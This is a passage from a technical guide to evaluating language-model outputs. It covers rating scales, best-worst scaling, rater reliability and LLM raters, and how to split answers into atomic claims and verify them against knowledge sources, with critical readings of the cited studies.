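In Tang and colleagues' study, best-worst scaling raised split-half reliability from 0.46 to 0.88 for CNN/DailyMail but made little difference for XSum, probably because the four models were close in quality on CNN/DailyMail. Their average ratings there ranged only from 3.86 to 4.02, and many summaries got a 4 or a 5. Such small differences lower reliability even when raters are careful, but best-worst scaling makes a worker choose between two summaries that would both have gotten a 5. On XSum, one model averaged 2.79 and the others at least 3.29, so even noisy ratings were enough to identify the weakest model.

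Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, found a similar advantage with 3,207 English words and short phrases. Crowd workers judged how positive or negative each term was, either on a nine-point scale or by best-worst scaling in groups of four. With the same number of judgements, split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30 percent as many judgements. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", reliability was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and only 0.17 for ratings.

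The saving may not apply to longer texts. Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted a choice among four terms as one judgement, which is reasonable when each term takes a second to read. But reading four chatbot answers takes about four times as long as reading one. Comparing summaries of the same article adds less reading time, because the rater reads the article only once.

Best-worst scaling also gives only relative results. If all four answers about the bridge give the wrong opening year, raters still pick one as best. Evaluators who need to know whether a model is accurate enough to use also need an absolute score.

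### A comparison of six methods

Popp and colleagues compared four ways of scoring the same eight answers, with five people using each, and also collected spoken and written comments. GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Luminous Base each produced one good and one bad answer. The table shows the projected cost of comparing the eight answers with enough people for adequate statistical power. The last two columns give the correlation (Kendall's tau) between people's scores and a program's measure of how similar each answer's meaning is to that of a reference answer.

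| Method | People needed | Projected cost | Models ranked second to fourth | Similarity and honesty | Similarity and comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 13 | €69 | Llama, Luminous, Mistral | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Yes or no | 160 | €1,044 | Llama, Luminous, Mistral | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Best-worst scaling | 153 | €1,170 | Mistral, Llama, Luminous | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Every pair | 187 | €2,297 | Luminous, Llama, Mistral | 0.67 | 0.36 |

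GPT-4 came first under every method, but the order of the other three changed. The paper's text ranks Mistral last throughout, but the best-worst scores in its appendix rank Mistral second. GPT-4 won largely because its bad answer was still sensible. Luminous's bad answer was a list of the letters A to E, and Mistral's repeated the same sentence until it ran out of space.

The projected costs are much less certain than they look. Participants took 26 minutes on average to rate the texts and 61 minutes to compare every pair, so comparing pairs cost about 2.3 times as much per person. The rest of the 33-fold difference in total cost comes from the number of people needed, which the researchers estimated from groups of five. In addition, people using best-worst scaling judged two criteria, whereas the others judged ten.

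Similarity to a reference answer is not a fair test of comprehensibility. The reference was one sentence saying that listening tests evaluate audio quality. A clear answer about bridges would differ greatly from it, and a tangled sentence with the right meaning could be very similar. Similarity is a better test of correctness and relevance, though an answer can closely resemble the reference and still get a detail wrong.

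The choice of texts also made high correlations easy to get. Popp and colleagues picked each model's bad answer for its low similarity to the reference, then used similarity again to validate the ratings. Three of the eight answers were gibberish or off the subject, and any method that ranked them below the other five would have a correlation of about 0.54 even if it ordered the texts within each group at random. Among the five sensible answers, the overall five-point ratings ordered only five of the ten pairs the same way as the similarity scores, which is no better than chance. The study's interviews are useful, but the study cannot show which method is most valid.

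### Raters per text

The number of raters should depend on how reliable one rating is. Rearranging the formula for the reliability of an average gives the number of raters, k, needed to reach a target reliability R when one rating has reliability r:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

If we use Tang and colleagues' alphas for the 5-point scale as rough values of r, each summary would need about 15 raters on XSum and 87 on CNN/DailyMail for its average rating to reach a reliability of 0.8. Their study used three raters per summary, which may be enough to compare models over 100 summaries each but not to score a single summary.

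Comparing models can take more data than most studies collect. In the simulations in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), a comparison of two models on 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item to reach statistical significance when the measure was average error. Adding raters helped more than adding items for that measure, but adding items helped more when the measure was how often each model won. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) similarly finds that many studies in which people choose the better of two outputs are too small to detect the improvements they test for. Evaluators should therefore use a pilot or a power calculation to show that their study is large enough.

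### Overlap between raters

If one rater scores all of model A's answers and another scores all of model B's, a difference in scores could mean that one model is better or that one rater is more lenient. Tang and colleagues avoided this by grouping all four models' summaries of five articles into a block and having three workers each judge the whole block. A severe worker therefore lowered every model's score by a similar amount.

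Limiting each worker to two blocks stopped a few people from dominating the results, but it left the blocks with few raters in common. Li and colleagues had every student score every item, which makes it easy to see how harshly each student scores but is practical only for small sets. A compromise is to have all raters score a few of the same texts, since the statistical models that correct for harshness need this overlap.

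Using the same raters repeatedly also affects the sample size. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) points out that earlier calculations treated ratings of different items as independent, although most raters score many items. A thousand ratings from five people contain less information about what people in general think than a thousand from 200 people.

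### Attention checks

Kiritchenko and Mohammad judged 5 percent of their terms themselves and mixed these in with the rest. They discarded all the work of anyone who got fewer than 70 percent of them right. Check items like these should have answers that no careful person would dispute, or researchers will exclude people for holding a different opinion.

A rater can pass an easy check and still miss factual errors, as Hosking and colleagues' annotators did. A study of accuracy therefore needs checks that a rater can pass only by reading the source. For example, an evaluator could change 1934 to 1943 in an otherwise correct answer about the bridge and see which raters notice.

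### When averages misstate preferences

Most studies average the ratings and declare the model with the highest average the best. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, prove that this can reverse a rater's real preference. They assume that a rater forms an impression of each text somewhere between 0 and 5 and rounds it up to a whole number. Then:

average rating = average impression + average amount of rounding

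Suppose model A's two answers both leave an impression of 3.0, and model B's leave impressions of 2.1 and 3.1. Model A has the higher average impression, 3.0 against 2.6. After rounding up, A's ratings are 3 and 3 and B's are 3 and 4, so B has the higher average rating, 3.5 against 3.0.

Rounding adds less than one point to any rating, so it can reverse the order of two models only when they are less than a point apart, as they are in many comparisons. But over hundreds of varied texts, rounding will often affect both models similarly, and then it can reverse only very small differences. A scale with more points, or a continuous one, reduces the problem.

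Averages can also mislead when raters use the scale differently. On a scale from 0 to 100, one rater may use only 0 to 10 and another only 90 to 100, so a point doesn't mean the same thing to both. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend showing all raters the same examples of the best and worst possible answers. This works for translation but not for stories, where good answers vary too much. An average can hide rare but serious failures, too. A chatbot that occasionally insults its users may be unusable despite a high average, so evaluators should report the share of very low scores as well.

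As an alternative to five-point ratings, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show raters several outputs from two systems and ask for the percentage chance that one system is the better writer. They tested this with 90 crowd workers, who read stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. The percentages matched all five results the researchers expected, while five-point ratings matched two.

This is weaker evidence against ratings than it seems, because the researchers inferred the expected results from model size and earlier studies. Workers rated the larger model higher in all three comparisons between neighbouring sizes, although two of the differences were not statistically significant. They also rated the largest model above human writers, where the researchers expected a tie. That difference was significant only at the 10 percent level, and the workers may really have preferred the model's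 stories.

### Scales for models that rate

Li and colleagues also had six language models rate on the same three scales, and compared the models' average scores with the students'. Agreement was highest on the 0-to-5 scale, with an intraclass correlation of 0.853, compared with 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10. This form of the correlation is lower when models score consistently higher or lower than students, as well as when they rank items differently.

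A 0-to-5 scale is a sensible default, but the best scale varied by task. Agreement was highest with 0 to 10 for answers to open-ended questions and with 0 to 100 for judging whether two sentences meant the same thing. Each task had only 25 items, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Agreement depended far more on the task than on the scale. On the 0-to-5 scale, it was 0.905 for sentence similarity but only 0.565 for truthfulness and 0.582 for summaries.

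A model may distinguish fewer levels of quality than its rating scale offers. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes an earlier test, ELITR-Bench, in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, its ratings separated only three levels of quality, at roughly 1 to 2, 3 to 5 and 6 to 10. According to *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), several studies have also found that models avoid the ends of the scale.

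Newer models remain sensitive to the rating scale. Jo and colleagues had five of them, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales, then grouped the scores into low, middle and high. Changing one feature of the scale, such as its length, moved about 20 percent of texts into a different group. Detailed scoring instructions made almost no difference, and more reasoning helped only slightly.

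Negative numbers caused particular trouble in toxicity ratings. On a continuous scale centred on zero, models put about half of the comments in the high category, compared with 12 to 22 percent when the scale had no negative numbers. The models seem to have treated zero as "not toxic", although it was the middle of the scale. As their main precaution, Jo and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring on at least one other scale to see whether the conclusion holds. They did not test ratings of accuracy or readability, but this check is easy enough to use for any property.

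### Signs of a failing study

Scores that bunch at the top of the scale, known as a ceiling effect, may mean that the texts are all good or that raters are missing errors. An evaluator can check which by adding texts with known mistakes. If those also get 4s and 5s, the raters are not measuring accuracy. If they get low scores, the original texts may be close in quality, and best-worst scaling may separate them better.

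Raters may also use different parts of the scale. Tang and colleagues measured this by dividing the overlap between two raters' ranges by the full range they covered together. If one rater's scores run from 1 to 4 and another's from 3 to 5, the overlap is one point out of four, or 0.25. On the 5-point scale, the average ratio was 0.88 for XSum and 0.67 for CNN/DailyMail. It was slightly lower on the 10-point scale for both datasets.

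Asking people to rate the same texts again shows whether their ratings are consistent. Tang and colleagues had 43 workers repeat 860 judgements after a week, without warning them. On the 5-point scale, a worker's rating of the same summary changed by 0.92 points on average, almost six times the gap between the best and worst models' averages on CNN/DailyMail. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's workers had an easier task, yet they changed 37 percent of their ratings when a term came up again within a few days.

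The direction of the changes matters too. A rater who gives two texts 4 and 3, and a week later 3 and 2, has become stricter but still prefers the same text. If the later scores are 3 and 4 instead, the rater's preference has reversed. If such reversals are common, the raters can't reliably tell the texts apart.

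## How to split a text into atomic claims

To split a text into atomic claims, an evaluator divides it into sentences, drops statements that nobody could check, and splits the remaining sentences into claims. Each claim must make sense alone, so the evaluator restores missing context, for example by replacing a pronoun with a name. Finally, the evaluator removes duplicates and confirms that every claim follows from the original text. A language model usually does most of this work, using written instructions and a few worked examples. Published methods combine, reorder or skip some of the steps, and the choice of method can change a text's score.

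### Why sentences are too large

A program can easily split a text into sentences, but a sentence often contains too many claims for a single verdict. The ChatGPT sentences that Min and colleagues studied in 2023 contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40 percent of the sentences were only partly supported. Some researchers had used a third label for partial support, but Min and colleagues argue that its definition may be subjective and lead to low agreement among annotators.

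FActScore therefore uses smaller units. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, receives each sentence with example splits and returns a list of facts. When people revised these lists for the human evaluation, they merged facts in 34 percent of cases and split them further in 18 percent, so they found the model's splits too fine more often than too coarse.

The table shows two ways to split the bridge answer, coarsely into five units and more finely into eight claims.

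| Coarse unit | Atomic claims in the unit |
|---|---|
| A. The Ostrey Bridge is a steel arch bridge over the River Senn. | 1. The Ostrey Bridge is a steel arch bridge. 2. The Ostrey Bridge crosses the River Senn. |
| B. Clara Venn designed the Ostrey Bridge, which opened in 1931. | 3. Clara Venn designed the Ostrey Bridge. 4. The Ostrey Bridge opened in 1931. |
| C. The Ostrey Bridge cost £240,000 to build. | 5. The Ostrey Bridge cost £240,000 to build. |
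| D. The Ostrey Bridge is 310 metres long. | 6. The Ostrey Bridge is 310 metres long. |
| E. The Ostrey Bridge carries two lanes of road traffic and a footpath. | 7. The Ostrey Bridge carries two lanes of road traffic. 8. The Ostrey Bridge carries a footpath. |

Units B and C each contain one of the two unsupported claims, so the coarse split gives a factual precision of 60 percent instead of 75. The answer gets no credit for naming the right designer, because her name shares a unit with the wrong year.

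Even the finer split could be divided further. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, argue that splitting has no clear endpoint. An evaluator can divide "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" into one claim per state, but could go on to extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Claim 1 could likewise become three claims: the Ostrey Bridge is a bridge, it has an arch, and it contains steel. These would add to the count of supported claims without providing more information about the answer's accuracy.

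### Which statements to check

FActScore's splitter turns everything in a text into claims. This works reasonably well for biographies, which consist mostly of facts, but other texts also contain opinions, advice, questions and figures of speech. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a model that explained in simple terms why beetroot is red, and compared betacyanin, the pigment responsible, to a superhero cape. An exhaustive splitter turns this harmless comparison into a claim, and the model's score falls because no source supports it.

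VeriScore, a method by Song and colleagues, extracts only verifiable claims. They define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, includes the details needed to identify what it refers to, and can be checked against a reliable outside source. The definition excludes personal experiences, opinions, hypotheticals, suggestions, advice and instructions. When they applied the method to text by GPT-4, it extracted 2.31 claims per sentence from continuations of non-fiction books, 2.08 from biographies and only 0.03 from short stories.

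Three annotators compared VeriScore's claims with those from SAFE, a method that adds instructions to FActScore's splitting prompt and then rewrites vague claims. They preferred VeriScore's list in 334 of 360 judgements. But they had to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce. A preference between two lists also does not show how much both missed.

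People can find it hard to decide what is verifiable. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators mark which sentences in Microsoft Copilot's answers contained a factual claim. The annotators' agreement (alpha) was 0.44 in the first practice round and rose to 0.72 in the final round, after they discussed their disagreements. An evaluator should therefore write down the rule for excluding statements and test it on a sample.

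Many sentences also mix facts with opinions. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's method, has a language model rewrite such sentences to keep only the verifiable part. For example, a good splitter would extract the numbers of stars and stripes from "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" but leave out "iconic".

### Medical advice

VeriScore's rule against extracting advice is a problem in medicine, where bad advice may be the greatest risk to a patient. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) compared splitters on 300 answers to medical questions. Doctors had written the original answers on Reddit, and a language model had added explanations and sympathetic remarks. VeriScore extracted an average of 3.9 claims per answer, and none from 44 of the answers, while FActScore's splitter extracted an average of 28.6.

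Many of FActScore's extra claims were useless or misleading. One answer stated that the doctors might recommend a specialist if the patient's tests were rare or uncommon. The splitter turned part of the condition into "The tests are rare", which the answer never asserted. It also produced "They may recommend that you see a specialist", which omits the condition and doesn't identify "they".

MedScore splits answers using a model prompted to keep conditions attached to the advice they limit and to turn commands into statements. It extracted 13.6 claims per answer. For example, "Take ibuprofen for your pain" would become a statement about ibuprofen as a treatment for pain, which a verifier can compare with the medical literature. The method excludes expressions of sympathy and accounts of the conversation, such as "I spoke with your doctor".

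Two annotators checked the claims that each method extracted from three of the answers. They judged 61 of the 75 claims from FActScore's splitter (81.3 percent) to be faulty, compared with 11 of 39 for MedScore and 1 of 10 for VeriScore. The most common faults in FActScore's claims were being unverifiable and depending on missing context, at 28 percent each. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.68.

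The 81.3 percent figure is weak evidence about FActScore's splitter in general. It comes from only three answers, and claims from the same answer tend to share faults. The researchers also based their list of faults on problems they had noticed when using this splitter on medical text. "Faulty" covers much more than misrepresenting the answer, and includes claims that merely repeat another one. Annotators marked only seven of the 75 claims as hallucinated, meaning that the splitter had distorted the text or added to it.

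### Restoring lost context

Splitting the bridge answer's second and third sentences could produce "It opened in 1931" instead of claim 4. A verifier with only this claim and the local history might guess what "it" means. But a verifier who searches the web could find the Empire State Building, which did open in 1931, and mark the bridge answer's error as supported.

Replacing a pronoun with a name is often enough to make a claim understandable on its own. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a pipeline that splits a sentence about Albert Einstein into one claim about relativity and another saying that "he" received the Nobel Prize. A rule detects the unresolved pronoun and replaces it with Einstein's name.

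A claim that names a person can still be ambiguous, because several people may have the same name. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. A claim that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships can appear true if the verifier finds evidence about another Ann Jansson. Gunjal and Durrett ask a language model whether a claim's main subject is ambiguous and which detail would identify the subject, such as a profession or year of birth. The model then adds that detail to the claim.

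They tested the method on 726 claims from biographies of people who share names, such as a swimmer and a footballer both called Dick Hanley. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and the evidence concerned the right person. Accuracy rose from 68.7 percent for the original atomic claims to 74.7 percent for the rewritten ones. For claims people had labelled as unsupported, accuracy rose from 22.4 to 38.8 percent, so most of these verdicts were still wrong.

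Other missing context can also change a verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence saying that John Smith supported government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles. If the extracted claim says only that Smith supports government regulations, a verifier may find that he opposes them in healthcare and mark the claim false, even though the original sentence was correct.

Sometimes the text doesn't contain enough information to settle what a sentence means. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies advanced in both fields or that each advanced in one. Claimify keeps such a sentence only if readers would probably agree on its meaning after seeing the question and the surrounding text. Otherwise it drops the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. This prevents verdicts based on a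 guess, but it could also let a model's claims go unchecked because they are vague. An evaluator should report how many sentences the splitter drops for this reason.

Claimify resolves ambiguity before it splits a sentence, while a pronoun and the name it refers to may still be close together. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) follows the same order and lets the model stop if it cannot restore the context. VeriScore gives the model up to three sentences before the current sentence and one after, so that it can split the sentence and fill in names at the same time. *DnDScore* (2024) describes DnD, which also does both in a single prompt.

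### How much context to add

Too much context can make a correct claim look wrong. In an example from Gunjal and Durrett, a model expanded "The album was released in 2018" to say that the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album was released in 2018. If the source confirms the date but does not call the album a compilation, a strict verifier marks the whole claim as unsupported.

To estimate how often this could happen, they wrote artificial evidence that left out one of the added details. The verifier rejected between 1.7 and 9.6 percent of claims in the dataset because they contained unnecessary information, depending on the rewriting prompt. This matters more for long texts, since a biography with dozens of claims could easily contain several such errors.

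Gunjal and Durrett recommend adding the detail that the largest number of relevant documents would confirm. To identify the rugby player Jason Martin, for example, "rugby player" is better than the name of a former club, because more pages about him will mention his sport. But their method relies on the language model's memory to decide whether a name is ambiguous. Metropolitansky and Larson object that relying on memory can introduce errors that were not in the text.

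*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) separates a claim's main statement from its context. Its example is "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." VeriScore keeps this as one claim, so a wrong year makes the entire claim unsupported. Making "France has a population of 64.5 million" a separate claim keeps an error in the year from affecting the verdict on the figure, but the claim no longer specifies the year or territory.

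TriQua stores the main statement as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches the year and the excluded territory as separate qualifiers:

(France, has population of, 64.5 million) + (time: 2026) + (excludes: overseas departments)

The verifier sees the complete statement and marks which parts are wrong. Claim 7 in the bridge answer could become "the Ostrey Bridge carries road traffic" with the qualifier "two lanes". If the local history mentioned three lanes, the answer would still get credit for saying that the bridge carries road traffic.

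Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested TriQua on 200 GPT-4 answers on difficult topics such as virology and business. One language model judged that 98.5 percent of TriQua's claims followed from the text, compared with 97.0 percent for VeriScore and 92.9 percent for RefChecker, which uses the three-part statements without qualifiers. More of VeriScore's claims made sense on their own, 98.0 percent compared with 95.4 percent for TriQua. A second judge model ranked TriQua and VeriScore the same way on both measures. These differences are small, and the researchers use the judgements to compare methods, not as gold labels.

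### Removing duplicates and errors

Splitters often produce overlapping claims. SAFE split a statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The last claim implies the other three. Song and colleagues warn that such overlap can give one piece of information too much influence on the score.

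An evaluator can find duplicate claims by comparing their wording or meaning. CREDENCE represents the meaning of each claim as a list of numbers, and flags a pair of claims as repetitive if their similarity is at least 0.92 out of a maximum of 1. But two very similar claims can contradict each other. If an answer gave the opening year as 1931 in one sentence and 1934 in another, removing one of the claims as a duplicate would hide the contradiction. It is safer to remove a claim only if another claim implies it.

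The splitter can also introduce or remove errors. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes how a splitter could correct a wrong birth date in a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. The verifier would then find support for the claim, although the original text was wrong. A splitter with more knowledge of the subject may be more likely to make this mistake, because it can supply the correct date.

To prevent this, an evaluator can compare each claim with the sentence it came from and discard any claim that doesn't follow from it. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) recommends this step. It removes errors that the splitter added, but it can't recover information that the splitter left out or altered, so someone also has to look for omissions. The comparison should include the surrounding sentences, because a sentence that begins with "It" doesn't show whether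 the splitter replaced the pronoun with the right name.

### How to measure the quality of a split

A good split has high coverage, correctness and atomicity. Coverage means the claims include all the information in the text that needs checking. Correctness means each claim follows from the text, whether or not the claim is true. Atomicity means each claim contains only one piece of information. Omitting the cost of the bridge would reduce coverage, changing 1931 to 1934 would reduce correctness, and joining the designer to the opening year, as in unit B, reduces atomicity.

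Researchers use several names for these qualities. Wanner and colleagues call correctness "coherence", while Metropolitansky and Larson call it "entailment". Metropolitansky and Larson leave out atomicity because splitting has no clear endpoint and earlier studies found that smaller claims do not consistently improve fact-checking.

Claimify was compared with three other methods on answers from Copilot. A language model divided each sentence into pieces of information, classified each piece as verifiable or not, and checked whether the extracted claims covered that piece.

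| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable information captured | Unverifiable information left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore's claims were almost always correct, but it missed nearly half of the verifiable information. SAFE and DnD captured much more of it, but also captured most of the opinions and other unverifiable material, since neither has instructions to exclude it. Claimify had the best balance between capturing verifiable information and excluding the rest. However, its designers also chose the measures, tested on only one collection of answers, and used the same version of GPT-4o to extract the claims and judge them. When they checked samples by hand, their judgements mostly matched the model's, including 75 of 80 on whether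 a claim followed from the text.

Metropolitansky and Larson also tested whether claims had enough context. They wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence for each version separately, and compared the verdicts. With Google as the search engine, the verdict changed for 11.5 percent of Claimify's claims and 13.0 percent of DnD's, with the other two methods in between. Missing context may not explain every change, because the two searches could return different pages and the model giving the verdicts could make mistakes.

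Verdicts can also match when the evidence is wrong. Suppose a sentence describes Stephen Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, and the splitter reduces it to the claim that someone named Miller "has been described as an architect." A page about a designer of buildings might support that claim, so the verdict could be right even though the evidence concerns the wrong person. An evaluator who audits a splitter should therefore read the evidence as well as the verdicts.

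Wanner and colleagues measure a splitter with DecompScore, the average number of claims per text that follow from the original sentences. A splitter that omits information or combines claims gets a lower score, so DecompScore rewards both coverage and atomicity. For the bridge answer, the fine split scores 8 and the coarse split scores 5. But Huang points out that a splitter could get a high score by repeating the same claim in different words.

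To detect repetition, DecMetrics puts two claims in the same group if one implies the other, and calculates how evenly the claims are spread over the groups:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. The fine split of the bridge answer has eight groups of one claim each, so H is log 8, or about 2.08. The coarse split scores about 1.61 and the unsplit answer scores 0. Adding a second copy of the opening-year claim to the fine split lowers H to 2.04. Adding a claim about something else would raise H even if the claim were invented, so the measure is useful only alongside checks of correctness and coverage.

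### How much the splitter affects the score

Wanner and colleagues applied several splitters to the same biographies, which 12 language models had written about 500 people, and calculated FActScores with the same verifier each time. They wrote the examples for one splitter themselves, following Bertrand Russell's theory that complex facts consist of simple properties and relations. Each claim in these examples gives one property of a thing or one relation between two things.

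| Splitter | Claims per biography | Claims that follow from the text | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with Russell-style examples | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| FActScore's examples with another instruction | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| Prompt from the WiCE dataset | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
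| Grammar program, with a model rewording its output | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |

The scores range from 24.1 to 35.3 percent, mostly because of the grammar program, which produced faulty claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about John Nash's two degrees. The other five splitters gave average scores within 2.3 points of one another, although the finest produced more than twice as many claims as the coarsest. On these biographies, faulty claims therefore affected the average score much more than claim size did.

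The splitter sometimes had a larger effect on individual models' scores. GPT-4's score ranged from 51.1 to 56.1 percent across the five prompts, and Alpaca 13B's from 35.1 to 40.8 percent. Differences this large could reverse a comparison between two similar models if the evaluator used a different splitter for each. The ranking was more stable with the same splitter for all the models. GPT-4 came first and ChatGPT second with all five prompts, but GPT-4 came third with the grammar program.

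The examples in a prompt seemed to matter more than its instructions. Wanner and colleagues got similar results from two differently worded instructions with the same examples, but the Russell-style examples added about 11 claims per biography. An evaluator adapting a splitter to a new kind of text should therefore start by writing good examples from text of that kind. Huang and colleagues did this for MedScore by correcting eight examples drafted by GPT-4o.

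The choice of splitter affected scores more for medical answers. When Huang and colleagues checked claims against medical literature, the same answers scored 45.3 percent with FActScore's splitter, 63.0 percent with MedScore's and 65.2 percent with VeriScore's. The VeriScore average leaves out answers in which it found no claims. VeriScore and MedScore gave similar results even though VeriScore checked less than a third as many claims, so two splitters can produce similar scores without checking the same information. Evaluators should report the splitter, the number of claims per text and the share of texts with no claims alongside the score.

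## How to check each claim, and how reliable the checks are

To check a list of claims, an evaluator chooses a knowledge source, and a verifier searches it for passages about each claim. The verifier then labels the claim and records the passage that justifies the label. Experts often disagree about claims, and they miss errors even in their own fields. Checking claims can still seem more objective than scoring an answer from 1 to 5, because anyone can look up whether a bridge opened in 1931.

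### Choosing the knowledge source

The knowledge source for checking a summary's faithfulness is the document it summarizes. Checking whether an answer is true requires a broader source. Min and colleagues used Wikipedia for biographies because it covers many people and is reasonably consistent. A web search covers much more but also returns unreliable pages.

The choice of evidence source can affect scores more than the differences between models do. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, compared five ways of training a model to be more factual. They checked the biographies the models wrote against both web search results and the subject's Wikipedia article. The original model's average precision was 35 percent with web search and 14 percent with Wikipedia. Two of the trained models scored below the original with web search but above it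 with Wikipedia.

Some of the drop probably came from searching only one article per person. Min and colleagues' annotators made a similar mistake when they rejected a claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Arbore's Wikipedia article didn't mention the job, but the newspaper's article did.

If an answer cites sources, the evaluator could check each claim against its citation. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, object that this check misses claims without citations and accepts claims whose cited source is outdated, disputed or unrepresentative. A systematic review, which gathers and appraises the studies on one question, is a stronger source. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, checked medical answers against reviews published by Cochrane. But a review covers a narrow subject, so it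 may not support a correct claim about something else.

### Finding the evidence

FActScore's automatic version retrieves the five Wikipedia passages most relevant to a claim. It then shows them to a language model with the claim and the question "True or False?" (Lage and Ostermann, 2025, *OpenFActScore*). VeriScore instead uses ten web search results. Both approaches suit claims that a single passage can settle, such as the year a bridge opened.

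Checking a claim about research may require reading several papers in full. Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Eval for such claims. It is an agent that plans several searches, summarises the documents it finds, and looks for details the summaries left out. It searches again if the evidence is insufficient and its budget allows. It was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE on the researchers' own test set, but they had used verification agents to help correct that set's labels, which may have favoured DeepFact-Eval.

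A poor search can make a true claim look unsupported. The verifier should record the search terms as well as the passage, so that a reviewer can tell a poor search from a thorough one that found nothing.

### The difference between "not supported" and "false"

A claim without adequate evidence, such as the one about the bridge's cost, may still be true. An evaluator who wants to know how much of an answer is false therefore needs separate labels for contradicted claims and claims without adequate evidence.

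Evaluators define their labels differently. The table shows how four studies' rules would apply to the bridge answer. One of the studies is *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI answers about politics and current events.

| Study | Source contradicts the claim (opened in 1931) | Source has no information (cost £240,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Not supported | Not supported |
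| Amatya and colleagues' human audit | Not supported | Cannot tell |
| Jung and colleagues | Contradicted | Not supported |
| Wilde and colleagues | False | True |

One study labels a claim "not supported" when evidence contradicts it, another when evidence is missing, and a third in either case. Wilde and colleagues label a claim "false" only when evidence clearly contradicts it, and "true" otherwise, even if the claim is ambiguous. Seven of the bridge answer's eight claims would therefore be true under their rule, but only six would be supported under Min and colleagues' rule.

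Of the 30 unsupported PerplexityAI claims that Min and colleagues examined, only 13 directly contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Five were subjective statements, which PerplexityAI had often copied from Wikipedia.

The rules should also cover claims that are only partly supported. In Amatya and colleagues' audit, evidence had to state or clearly imply every part of a claim, including names, dates and numbers. Annotators chose "cannot tell" if the evidence covered only part of the claim or was about a different person with the same name.

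### Missing, outdated and conflicting evidence

Missing information is stronger evidence against some claims than others. Min and colleagues' annotators rejected a claim that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Her Wikipedia page didn't mention the film, and the film's page didn't mention her. This is a good reason to doubt the claim, because one of the two pages would normally mention a notable role. A local history could easily leave out a bridge's cost, so the omission is weak evidence against a claim about that cost. An evaluator can label a claim like this "no evidence found" and check another source.

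An outdated source can make a correct claim look wrong. Amatya and colleagues used a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, which can't confirm anything that happened later. But a fixed copy lets other researchers repeat the check, whereas live search results change. For news, Wilde and colleagues told fact-checkers the date of each response so they could judge its claims by the information available at the time.

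Sources can also conflict. Suppose a county record gives 1931 as the Ostrey Bridge's opening year and the local history gives 1934. An evaluator could decide in advance which kind of source takes priority, or label the claim "disputed". Without such a rule, two careful verifiers could reach opposite verdicts depending on which source they found first. FActScore assumes that the information in its source doesn't conflict, which is reasonable for most of Wikipedia but not for the whole web.

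### FActScore's human study

Min and colleagues ran an early test of how well people agree about atomic claims. They had InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI write biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, and freelancers labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Factual precision was 42.5 percent for InstructGPT, 58.3 percent for ChatGPT and 71.5 percent for PerplexityAI.

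Two freelancers labelled the same facts for a tenth of the data. They agreed on 96 percent of InstructGPT's facts, 90 percent of ChatGPT's and 88 percent of PerplexityAI's. If both freelancers used the three labels in the study's overall proportions, they would agree by chance on about 39, 45 and 55 percent of the facts, respectively. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be about 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73.

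This is strong agreement, but Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because the facts in them are easy to judge. The results don't show that people would agree as well about medical advice or politics.
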